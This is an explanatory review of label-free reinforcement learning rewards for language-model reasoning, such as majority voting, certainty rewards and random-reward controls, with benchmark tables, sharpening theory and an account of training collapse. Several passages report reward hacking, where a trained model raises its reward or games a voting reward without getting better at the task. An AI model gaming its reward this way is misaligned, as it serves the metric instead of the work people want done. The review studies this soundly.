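Voting works only where a program can compare answers, which rules out essays. Zhang, Wu and colleagues extended voting to short free-form answers in subjects such as physics and economics by having a 1.5-billion-parameter model judge whether two answers are equivalent. An earlier attempt with a 300-million-parameter model grouped answers badly, and training often ended in reward hacking, where the model being trained raised its reward without getting better at the task. The judging model was trained on labelled data, although it never judges whether an answer is correct.

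They also filtered the questions heavily, dropping any whose reference answer was longer than 128 characters or whose text contained "prove" or "proof". Reference answers therefore helped select the questions, even though the reward didn't use them.

Voting works especially badly for proofs, because the question already states the conclusion. Every attempt ends with that conclusion, so agreement on it carries no information. Comparing the arguments themselves would require checking them, which voting was supposed to make unnecessary. Code is also hard to compare, because two programs can do the same thing in completely different ways, so a vote on their text would be useless. A vote on their outputs would work better, but someone has to supply the inputs, which is part of the work of writing tests.

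Majority voting does not suit tasks with several correct answers, even when those answers are short and comparable. The vote rewards one correct answer and treats the others as errors. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the share of valid solutions that models found on such tasks. On a task of reconstructing three-dimensional structures, Qwen3-8B found 9% of the valid solutions after TTRL and 55% after training with correctness labels and a bonus for rare solutions. In several of the three-dimensional settings, TTRL brought accuracy close to 100% while the model settled on one dominant solution.

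## How much do these rewards improve reasoning, and what exactly improves?

On mathematics benchmarks, label-free rewards often raise a small model's score almost as much as rewards based on correct answers do. But much of the increase can come from the model learning to properly present answers it already found before this training. In one widely used model, rewards assigned at random produce most of the gain.

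### The headline numbers

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with Intuitor on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition math problems. For comparison, they ran GRPO with an answer key on the same problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, which tests a skill the training problems did not cover.

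| Model | MATH500, untrained | MATH500, ground truth | MATH500, Intuitor | LiveCodeBench, untrained | LiveCodeBench, ground truth | LiveCodeBench, Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 30.0 |

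Intuitor scored slightly below training with the answer key on the two smaller models, and level with it or slightly above on the two larger ones. Zhao and colleagues also tried a vote among the rollouts as the reward on the 3-billion-parameter model. The vote matched the answer key on MATH500, at 63.6%, and neither reward improved code (8.6% with the vote).

The jump from 9.3% to 15.3% on LiveCodeBench is the most surprising result, but it depends on the KL penalty. Raising the coefficient from the usual 0.005 to 0.01 lowered the score to 13.0%. A coefficient of 0.0001 gave 9.0% and no penalty gave 8.1%, both slightly worse than before training. MATH500 scores stayed between 59.8% and 61.8% across these settings.

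The gains outside the Qwen family were smaller. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH problems rose from 43.6% to 47.6% with Intuitor and to 49.4% with rewards based on the answer key. The accuracy of OLMo-2-7B, whose training data is public, rose from 30.2% to 37.2% with Intuitor and to 37.4% with the answer key.

Voting has produced the largest reported gains. Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500 and from 35.6% to 68.1% on problems from the AMC, an American school competition. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 55.8% to 83.2% and Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6% to 63.7%. The models were tested on the same questions they trained on, so these scores are not comparable with Intuitor's scores on new questions.

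Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SRT on three separate sets and measured its average accuracy on new questions from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. When the training set was MATH or past AIME problems, SRT performed about as well as training with an answer key. When it was DAPO, the largest set, SRT reached about 75% of the final performance of training with an answer key and then declined.

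### How quickly the gains arrive

Certainty rewards produce most of their improvement in the first few updates. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 58 steps of 128 problems each. After 10 steps it scored 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. At the end it scored slightly lower, at 61.2% and 79.2%. Ground-truth training was slower, with 59.6% on MATH500 at step 10, but later reached 63.6%.

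Zhao and colleagues attribute the fast start to a reward that scores every token instead of giving the answer a single score. The model may instead have had something easy to learn. Ten steps cover only 1,280 competition problems, which are unlikely to teach a model much mathematics but could teach it to put its answer in a box and stop writing.

### Answers the model already had

Qwen2.5-1.5B is the clearest case, rising from 0.2% on GSM8K before training to 71.1% after Intuitor. Zhao and colleagues explain that the base model struggled with chat-style prompts and wrote repetitive nonsense, which training sharply reduced. MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, was their only accuracy benchmark that used its own prompt style instead of the chat format. On it, the same model rose only from 29.7% to 31.0%. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 37.7% to 37.9%, while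 ground-truth training took it to 40.3%. MMLU-Pro depends partly on factual knowledge, which practice on mathematics would not improve, so these small changes are suggestive rather than conclusive.

Some of the larger models also had low starting scores that are hard to explain by lack of ability. Qwen3-14B solved 79.4% of the competition problems in MATH500 but only 48.0% of the much easier problems in GSM8K. Intuitor raised the GSM8K score to 86.4% and the MATH500 score to 83.4%. A model that can do competition mathematics can almost certainly do grade-school arithmetic, so most of the 38-point gain on GSM8K probably came from presenting answers better. Zhao and colleagues noticed a problem of this kind in Qwen2.5-7B, which before training would solve the question and then start on an unrelated one.

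Their LiveCodeBench examples show the same thing in code. The prompt included a template with the line "YOUR CODE HERE". On one problem, the 3-billion-parameter model returned the template unchanged before training and after 10 and 20 steps. After 30 steps it wrote a plan followed by a wrong program, and after 40 steps a correct one. Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor's models tended to explain their approach before writing code, whereas models trained with ground-truth rewards usually wrote the code immediately, sometimes returned the empty template, and once refused to help. Learning to return a program instead of a blank template is not an improvement in reasoning, though learning to plan before coding might well be.

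To measure the effect of formatting directly, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and sorted its MATH500 responses by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format. The counts below total 495 or 496 responses at each step.

| Response | Before training | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
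| Wrong answer, right format | 169 | 204 | 233 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

(The paper gives 235 right answers at step 40, but the two totals for that row are swapped.)

On a benchmark that requires the right format, the model would get credit for 28 more problems at step 20, a gain of almost six points, but its number of right answers fell by two. By step 40 it had lost 30 right answers, and its official score was back where it started. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the early gain came from better instruction following. Their analysis covers only one model and has no equivalent count for ground-truth training, which probably also fixes formatting. It does not show that every label-free gain comes only from formatting and instruction following. But the run used the same starting model and training problems as Zhao and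 colleagues' 3-billion-parameter run, and its gain on MATH500 was similar in size.

Many formatting failures happen because the response reaches the token limit. Zhang and colleagues limited MATH500 responses to 3,072 tokens. In one of their examples, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct product of eight sines after about 2,900 tokens, began to check it with another method and reached the limit before it could box the answer. After 40 steps of training with a token entropy reward, the model solved the problem concisely.

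When responses have a tight length limit, learning to stop sooner raises math scores. With the same reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 by step 80. On AIME 2025, which is harder and had a limit of 20,480 tokens, the model's score rose from 50.0% to 61.5% at step 20, then fell to 30.8% by step 80. The MATH500 results alone would have made the training look successful.

### Cheaper ways to get the same gain

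If the gain comes from better use of existing ability, simpler methods should also produce it, and ordinary instruction tuning does. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the developers' instruction-tuned version of the model, scored 63.6% on MATH500 and 86.0% on GSM8K before any label-free training. Both scores are higher than those Intuitor achieved from the base model, and label-free training made the instruction-tuned model worse.

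Prompting can also raise scores. In a critique of several reinforcement learning results, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method that claims to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt and requires no training. They note that some papers instead compare their trained models with weak zero-shot scores. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a single irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on MATH500 over the developers' default prompt. When a change of wording can raise scores that much, part of any gain over the default prompt may have little to do with learning.

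### Rewards from a coin toss

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the reward matters by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards, assigned regardless of what each rollout contained. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were based on the answer key.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. GRPO tracks the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. With a common setting, clipping cancels any push that would move this ratio further outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 but allows pushes back towards it. Random rewards push each token up as often as down, so the pushes cancel on average inside the range. Below 0.8 only upward pushes remain, and above 1.2 only downward ones.

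If a token starts with a probability of 0.9, the ratio of its new probability to its old one cannot exceed about 1.11, because its probability cannot exceed 1. The upper limit therefore never applies to it, and clipping can only push its probability up. A token that starts at 0.1 can hit either limit. Clipping thus favors tokens that the model already strongly preferred.

Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code that is never run. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses that did this from 65% to over 90%. Rewards that improved Qwen models often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which may lack a useful habit for the training to amplify.

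Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with random rewards, using chat-style prompts. The model's performance degraded severely, while Intuitor improved it in the same set-up. They take this as evidence that Intuitor's gains are not trivial. The comparison shows that the certainty score carried some useful information for that model, but not whether the information was about mathematics or about writing tidy responses. A model that writes coherent text and boxes its answer may well be more certain of its words than one that rambles.

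Random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts that contained only random tokens and an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but the outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. This is strong evidence for elicitation, meaning that training brings out an ability the model already had. The prompts contained no problems to learn from and the rewards did not depend on correct answers, so the ability must have come from earlier training.

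### Did the model remember the test?

Benchmark contamination is another possible source of gains, since a model that saw the test questions during pretraining may be able to recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined this in the Qwen2.5 family. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH500 when shown the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

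*Reasoning or Memorization?* then introduced a generator of arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, only accurate rewards, not random or incorrect ones, produced steady improvement over the base model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that meaningless rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Other researchers put less weight on contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, though it also notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and validation sets are so similar. *Checking the Checkers* summarises three competing explanations: clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model. Some researchers favour the third because they calculate that the clipping effect is too small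 to matter and see gains in models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so the reviewers consider the question open. They also report that Shao and colleagues' random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which was held after Qwen2.5 was released.

This matters for label-free training because many of its best results come from Qwen2.5 models on MATH500 and AIME 2024. Voting may benefit especially, because if a model has memorised an answer, its rollouts will tend to agree on it, and the vote will look more reliable than it would on a new question.

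Contamination affects comparisons between methods less than it affects the size of the gains, since ground-truth and label-free training start from the same model. But matching ground-truth training is less meaningful on a benchmark where random rewards produce almost three quarters of the ground-truth gain. Zhao and colleagues' OLMo-2 result avoids part of this problem because OLMo-2's training data are open to inspection. In that experiment, Intuitor and ground-truth training both gained about seven points.

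### Code, where the answer key pulls ahead

Jin and colleagues compared their four certainty rewards with ground-truth training on code. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which its developers had already fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples. They trained it on 6,753 programming problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench. Since the model had already learned to write long solutions, it should have had less formatting to fix.

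Certainty rewards did well at first. The token entropy reward peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, and the trajectory entropy reward at 15.1% after 50. Training on real test results reached 15.4% after 100 steps. After that, the certainty rewards levelled off or declined, and self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200. With responses of up to 16,000 tokens, training on real test results scored 17.9% at step 80, and the best certainty reward scored 14.7%.

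The comparison may even overstate how well the certainty rewards do against ground-truth training, which had a better recipe. With three passes over each batch of rollouts and a much looser clipping limit, ground-truth training reached 17.7%. With certainty rewards, three passes either sped up collapse or didn't help.

Jin and colleagues also ran a random-reward control on two models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with a 16,000-token limit, scored 15.2% with random rewards, 14.5% with the best certainty reward and 18.5% with real tests. On AIME 2024 and 2025, random rewards beat all four certainty rewards. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 15.5% with random rewards and 17.1% with the best certainty reward, though at different length limits, and about 22% with real tests. In these experiments, certainty rewards worked only about as well as random rewards.

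Qwen3-4B was the exception. Self-certainty brought it to 41.5% on the older set of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 34.6% for ground-truth training, and it kept its lead until the run ended at step 105. On the newer set the two methods were about level, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can learn from certainty rewards without collapsing. But the 7-billion-parameter model did not benefit in the same way, so size alone cannot explain the result. They also ran no random-reward control on Qwen3-4B.

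### Certainty training as a warm-up

Even if certainty rewards only help early on, they might be useful as a label-free first stage before ground-truth training. The two studies that tested this reached different conclusions.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass over MATH with Intuitor and then one pass with the answer key. It scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the answer key. On GSM8K the scores were nearly the same (83.8% and 83.4%). The researchers suggest that Intuitor makes the model's reasoning more confident and coherent, which makes it easier for ground-truth training to pick out the correct steps. Combining the two rewards in a single update gave 63.2%, slightly below the answer key alone.

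Jin and colleagues found no such benefit on code. They took models from different points in self-certainty training and trained them for 40 more steps on real tests. The model from step 50 reached 15.1%, compared with 15.4% for ground-truth training from scratch, while the models from steps 80 and 105 reached 12.5% and 12.0%. Starting with the other certainty rewards also did no better than training from scratch, although the timing of the switch mattered much less after training on token entropy or the top-two gap.

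The starting models may explain the disagreement. Qwen2.5-3B is a base model that still had to learn how to respond to a chat prompt, and a warm-up could teach it that. Jin and colleagues' model already knew how to lay out a solution, so a warm-up had little to add. Chance could also explain the disagreement. With 500 questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of about two points, so a 2.8-point difference between two runs is not very convincing. Doubling the number of rollouts per question alone raised Intuitor's score by 3.2 points.

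A warm-up that adds no accuracy could still save money on labels. Jin and colleagues recommend it as a way to postpone writing test cases, provided training switches to real tests before the model collapses. Whether this saves anything depends on how much the same 40 steps would have achieved with ground-truth training instead.

### Elicitation or new ability?

Zuo and colleagues make the best case that label-free training can do more than elicit abilities the model already has. The accuracy of the starting model's majority vote traditionally limits self-training, because the votes are the only source of labels. Their method, TTRL, exceeded this limit. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC problems, the accuracy of single responses and of a vote among 16 responses both kept rising. If training had only taught the model to give its most common answer every time, the accuracy of the vote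 would have stayed the same.

The formatting results weaken this argument. If many of the starting model's responses are cut off or lack a readable answer, its vote understates its ability, and fixing the format would improve the vote as well. Shafayat and colleagues also compared test-time training with a simple vote among 32 responses from the untrained model, and they describe the further gain from training as relatively limited, though noticeable.

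Transfer between benchmarks is similarly ambiguous evidence of better reasoning. Zuo and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark substantially improved its scores on the others, which rules out simple memorisation of the training questions. But a habit such as boxing the answer or reasoning in code would also carry over.

Models that have already had extensive reasoning training provide a better test, since they should have few formatting problems left. Zuo and colleagues raised DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. They allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, so truncation is less likely to explain the gain. The same model gained only 1.3 points on MATH500, where it started at 89.6%. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the larger gain amounts to about five, and the model had trained on the test questions for many passes. It could have become more consistent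 on problems it already solved half the time without getting better at new ones.

For base models, elicitation explains most of the evidence. The gains come within a few steps, they are largest where the starting score is implausibly low, and prompts or instruction tuning can produce gains of similar size. Zhao and colleagues also report a failure that fits this explanation. Llama-3.2-3B-Base stayed near zero on MATH throughout Intuitor training, probably because it could not handle the chat format at all, so certainty rewards had no good responses to reinforce.

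How much these rewards improve reasoning models is still an open question. Answering it would require problems written after the model's release, a generous length limit, a well-prompted baseline and a random-reward control. Jin and colleagues' Qwen3-4B run comes close to meeting these requirements. It tied with ground-truth training on the newer problems, but it had no random-reward control, so we can't tell how much of its gain came from the certainty reward.

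## Why do these rewards amplify what the model already believes?

Much of the early gain from label-free training seems to come from abilities the model already had. One reason to expect this is that the reward depends on what the model currently prefers. Each update strengthens that preference, which then determines the next reward. He et al. analysed this loop mathematically for majority votes and concluded that training sharpens the model's initial distribution. Probability moves towards the answer the model already favoured, whether or not it is right.

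### One ideal update

The derivation starts from the usual objective with a KL penalty:

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

Here β is the penalty's coefficient. For a fixed set of rewards, the model that maximises this objective has a simple form:

new probability of a response = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / normalising constant

The normalising constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Majority-vote rewards are either 1 or 0, so an ideal update multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone and then rescales everything. Rescaling does not affect ratios, so the odds of the majority answer (its probability divided by the probability of all other answers together) change by a fixed factor:

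new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

Suppose β is 1, and a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and other answers 25% of the time. The odds of that wrong answer are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and each ideal update multiplies them by about 2.72.

| Ideal updates | Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
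| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The majority answer's probability would rise by the same amounts if that answer were correct, because the formula does not include correctness. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on adapting models that handle both images and text to unlabelled test data, also includes a proof that when the majority is wrong, a majority-vote update pushes the right answer below its starting probability.

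A larger β slows the process without changing its direction. Reaching 93% takes 30 ideal updates with β at 10, compared with three with β at 1.

The choice of reference model matters more. He and colleagues reset the reference to the current model at every step, which is why the gains compound. GRPO's penalty normally uses a frozen copy of the starting model, so the ideal odds are always the starting odds times e^(1/β), and the example would stop at 64%. A frozen reference therefore limits sharpening in principle, but the coefficients used in practice are too small for the limit to matter. Zhao and colleagues used β = 0.005 for Intuitor, which makes e^(1/β) equal to e^200 and the ideal probability practically 100%.

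The default runs by He and colleagues had no KL penalty, so β has no literal counterpart in them. The formula is better read as describing which way voting pushes the model than as predicting how fast the model changes.

### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues then ask what happens when the vote and the update repeat. Their theorem rests on two assumptions:

- **Majority stability:** the most common answer among the rollouts is the same at every step.
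- **Effective learning:** the probability of that answer rises at every step.

They conclude that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1, and that the probability left for other answers shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. The responses that reach the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so the model could still write many different derivations.

The effective learning assumption is too weak to guarantee that the probability converges to 1. The probability could rise from 40% to 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on without ever passing 50%. The proof in the paper's appendix guarantees convergence by using a stronger condition, that each step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal update.

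The stated rate also requires every update to be ideal, and even then it is exact only in the limit. In the example above, the leftover probability falls from 60% to 36%, 17% and 7%, so the factors are 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, approaching e^(−1), or 0.37, from above. If each update covered only a tenth of the distance to the ideal, the factor would approach 0.94. The appendix also reverses an inequality, treating the eventual rate as a bound on the earlier, slower steps. The model still converges after the correction, because the leftover probability shrinks proportionally faster with each step, so a bound based on the first step holds for all later ones.

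Even the stronger condition may not describe GRPO. Unanimous votes, which produce no update, become more and more common as the majority answer nears 100%. *Co-RL* (2026) contains an analysis of the average GRPO update for a question with two possible answers and an odd number of rollouts, K. The probability of an answer rises if it is above one half and falls if it is below, so 50% is an unstable balance point. Near 100%, the equation reduces to:

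rate of change of leftover probability ≈ −learning rate × √(K − 1) × (leftover probability)²

Because the leftover probability shrinks at a rate roughly proportional to its square, each halving takes about twice as long as the one before. The model still converges on one answer, but more slowly than the theorem implies.

To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained on four MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer never changed on any problem. Its share of the rollouts started between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps and reached 98.5% to 99.8% by step 50. On one problem, the probability of all other answers fell from 8.9% at step 20 to 0.2% at step 50, which is much closer to a geometric decline than *Co-RL*'s equation would suggest. Common optimisers rescale small gradients, which may explain the difference. But the multiplier was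 not constant either. The majority answer's odds on that problem grew by about 18% per step up to step 10, 32% per step over the next ten and 14% per step after that.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues had published a similar result nine months earlier, in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (June 2025). The paper introduced CoVo, a reward based on the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. Its Proposition 1 states that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, and that if this answer is wrong, the model ends up gaming the reward. The proposition does not include a KL penalty or give a rate of convergence.

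Zhang, Yao and colleagues prove that the log-probability of the favoured answer rises at every step. Because it cannot exceed zero, they infer that it must converge to zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1. This doesn't follow, because a rising sequence can settle below its upper bound. He and colleagues' main text has the same gap. Here it is easy to close because Zhang, Yao and colleagues assume a tabular policy, in which every output has its own adjustable logit. The log-probability then rises at each step by at least the learning rate times p(1 − p)², where p is the current probability. As p rises, this amount can shrink to zero only if p approaches 1. The proof also assumes that the most likely answer wins every vote, so it depends on majority stability just as much as the later theorem does.

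### Can the favoured answer lose?

A stable majority is plausible with 1,024 rollouts, but He and colleagues use eight by default, and votes among so few rollouts are noisy. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45% of the time, the less likely answer wins a vote of nine rollouts 38% of the time, and the update then rewards it.

*PowerFlow* (2026) avoids the problem in a convergence proof by averaging the reward over all possible votes. If the model starts with a single most likely output, training converges to that output, without a separate assumption that the majority is stable. Actual training uses only the votes that occur, however, so an early run of unlucky votes can make a different answer the most likely.

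Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. In a simulated example with ten options, two close leaders and eight rollouts per step, the runner-up won in 30% of runs. For a model with a separate logit for each answer, they prove that for small steps:

chance that the runner-up wins ≈ chance that a standard normal variable exceeds gap / (σ × √step size)

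The gap is the initial difference between the two leaders' logits, and σ measures the noise in the votes. If the leaders start tied, each is equally likely to win. Smaller steps make the initial leader more likely to win, because each vote moves the model less and the noise averages out over more votes.

In the simulation, the leading answer usually stopped changing well before either answer reached 95%. Hwang and colleagues also trained real models on multiple-choice questions. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached the 95% threshold, and the answer did not change afterwards on any of them.

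With noise, training therefore amplifies whichever answer is ahead after the first few votes. This is usually the model's initial favourite, unless the top answers start out close. Noise doesn't particularly favour correct answers, since an unlucky vote can displace a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

### Does the argument extend to certainty rewards?

He et al. write most label-free rewards as a comparison between the model's distribution and a fixed or sharp "anchor" distribution. For trajectory entropy, the anchor puts all its weight on the token the model drew. For majority voting, it puts all its weight on one answer. With both, a response scores higher the more closely the model's distribution matches the anchor. Self-certainty instead uses the uniform distribution as its anchor, and the score rises as the model's distribution moves away from it.

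From this they derive a condition called reward-confidence monotonicity, under which the response that the model assigns a higher probability also gets a higher reward. An ideal update then multiplies the ratio of the higher probability to the lower one by e^(reward gap/β), which makes the ratio larger. When the reward is based on votes, the condition applies to answers instead of individual responses.

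They describe this as a proof sketch, and the condition doesn't hold for every reward it is meant to cover:

- **Whole-response probability**, the reward in RLSC, satisfies it by definition.
- **Trajectory entropy** satisfies it only when responses have equal lengths or the score is not divided by length, as the earlier example of 100-token and 400-token responses illustrates.
- **Token entropy** can give equal rewards to responses with very different probabilities. Two responses that differ only in their last token pass through exactly the same distributions, so they score the same.
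- **Self-certainty** is excluded from the proposition, because an unlikely response can also pass through sharply peaked distributions. He and colleagues argue informally that it still leads to sharpening.

For most certainty rewards, then, the evidence for sharpening comes more from experiments than from proof. Zhang and colleagues, for example, saw entropy fall in their *No Free Lunch* runs. Falling entropy shows that the model is concentrating its probability, but not which answer it is settling on.

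That answer can differ from the one a vote would pick. Suppose a model reaches answer A through six derivations, each with a probability of 10%, and answer B through a single derivation with a probability of 40%. A vote with β at 1 would raise A from 60% to 80%. With the undivided trajectory entropy reward and the same β, an ideal update squares each response's probability and rescales. A's six derivations then contribute 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 and B's single derivation contributes 0.16, so B rises from 40% to 73%. Both rewards amplify something the model already preferred, which is its most common answer under voting and its most probable single response under trajectory entropy.

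### Training on one problem at a time

If label-free rewards only amplify existing preferences, training on a single problem should rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one. To test this, He and colleagues drew 25 problems at random from MATH500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 passes. They used the length-averaged trajectory entropy reward and estimated the average reward, which the algorithm subtracts, from eight rollouts. Throughout training, they recorded whether the model's answer was right under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so involves no randomness.

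The greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only three of the 25 problems (12%). Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, a net gain of one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its initial preference.

The three exceptions are consistent with sharpening. On the two problems that improved, the highest-reward rollout was usually right throughout training, even though the greedy answer started out wrong. Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so it can miss the response with the highest overall score. Training on the whole response made the model more likely to produce a solution that it already scored highly. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong.

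The experiment found three changes in only 25 problems, so the true rate for this model could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The measure also records only whether an answer is right, so it would miss a switch from one wrong answer to another.

### Wrong training problems, right answers elsewhere

The same team then picked six MATH500 problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. They trained on each one separately, as before, and tested the model on two held-out problems. The greedy answers on both test problems went from wrong to right. If the problems were independent, this training could only have entrenched errors on the six.

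He and colleagues explain this by saying that sharpening generalises. Training on one problem makes the model favour its high-confidence responses on every problem, which helps wherever those responses tend to be right. Training must also have changed which tokens were most probable, because uniformly sharpening the next-token distributions, as lowering the sampling temperature does, would keep the same token first at every position and leave the greedy answer unchanged.

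The choice of test problems seriously limits this result. Both problems had already improved when the model trained on them directly, so the researchers knew that the model's high-reward responses to them were mostly right. The experiment is a fair test of whether sharpening can transfer, but a poor guide to how often it helps. He and colleagues did not report a matching test on problems where the model was confidently wrong. The same explanation predicts that the model's answers to those problems would stay wrong or get worse.

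The improvement may also depend little on the content of the six problems. Qwen3-1.7B-Base is a base model, so the training may only have brought out an ability it already had, as coin-toss rewards did with OLMo-2.

Voting produced a similar result on a slightly larger scale. He and colleagues selected 32 training problems, on most of which a wrong answer had won a vote among 64 responses, usually by a clear margin. They then trained on these problems, using votes among eight responses to choose the pseudo-labels. At a few early steps, one or two of the 32 pseudo-labels were right, and after step 100 none were. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and on AMC problems still improved. The researchers suggest that with so few problems, the model memorises isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. This could explain why the wrong labels did little damage, but not why accuracy improved.

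A third result is harder to reconcile with a theory that treats each question alone. As in Zuo and colleagues' TTRL experiments, training on a benchmark's own questions took models past the starting model's majority vote, which could not happen if every question simply locked into its starting majority. He and colleagues trained two models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and compared them with votes among 1,024 responses from the untrained versions:

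| Model | Untrained, vote of 1,024 | Trained, single response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

The 7-billion-parameter model's gain is about five problems. Unless formatting failures made the untrained vote look worse than it was, some questions must have moved from a wrong majority to a right answer. Vote noise alone probably didn't cause this, because it should not favour right answers.

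### How one question's update reaches another

The theorem does not account for shared parameters. Because parameters are shared, raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of other answers, to the same question and to different ones.

This could help when the updates from many questions are added together. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Hwang et al., 2026) attributes the success of majority-vote training to cancellation within a batch. Wrong votes on different questions tend to push the parameters in inconsistent directions, so much of their effect cancels out. If right votes share useful patterns, such as checking a calculation, their effects add up. A batch of mostly mediocre pseudo-labels could then produce an update similar to one based on an answer key. Cancellation wouldn't explain the six-problem result, though, because He and colleagues trained on each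 problem separately, so there were no wrong votes on other questions to cancel.

Hwang and colleagues measured how shared parameters affect which answer to a question wins. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro using LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. When the less popular options lose votes, the update lowers their logits and, through the shared parameters, also lowers the logit of whichever leading option is more closely linked to them. The trailing options can therefore decide which leader wins. Hwang and colleagues estimated these links before training and used them to predict which answer each question would lock into. These predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, even when up to 64 questions shared the parameters. A simpler formula that ignored the links fitted the results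 only if they inflated its step size by a factor of 12 to 40.

This suggests that the per-question theory describes the pressure on any one answer well but predicts poorly what happens to a whole model. The answer a model initially favours has an advantage, and most single-problem runs end with the model more confident in it. But the model's performance on other questions depends on what the updates have in common, which the theorem does not account for.

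Hwang and colleagues cite work by Ding (2026) showing that questions that share parameters can also collapse together. An extreme case occurred when He and colleagues tested whether a model can reach the ideal update for a fixed set of votes. They sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, computed the majority-vote rewards once and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The model ended up agreeing completely with the original votes, as the formula predicts, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems fell to zero.

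## What does collapse look like?

When label-free training fails, accuracy on new questions tends to rise, level off and then fall while the reward keeps climbing. Collapse is the last stage, when accuracy falls steeply. The reward largely determines what a collapsed model writes. The model may answer in a few words, repeat one character until it reaches the length limit, or reason sensibly through a physics problem and then answer 0, as it does for every other question.

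### Rise and fall

He and colleagues followed the whole course of collapse in one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained with a majority-vote reward. They used DAPO, the set of about 17,000 competition problems on which SRT's performance had declined, and also trained the model with ground-truth rewards for comparison. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem. Early in training, the majority-vote reward led to accuracy as high as or higher than ground-truth training on all three benchmarks. Later, accuracy under the majority-vote reward fell while the reward kept rising.

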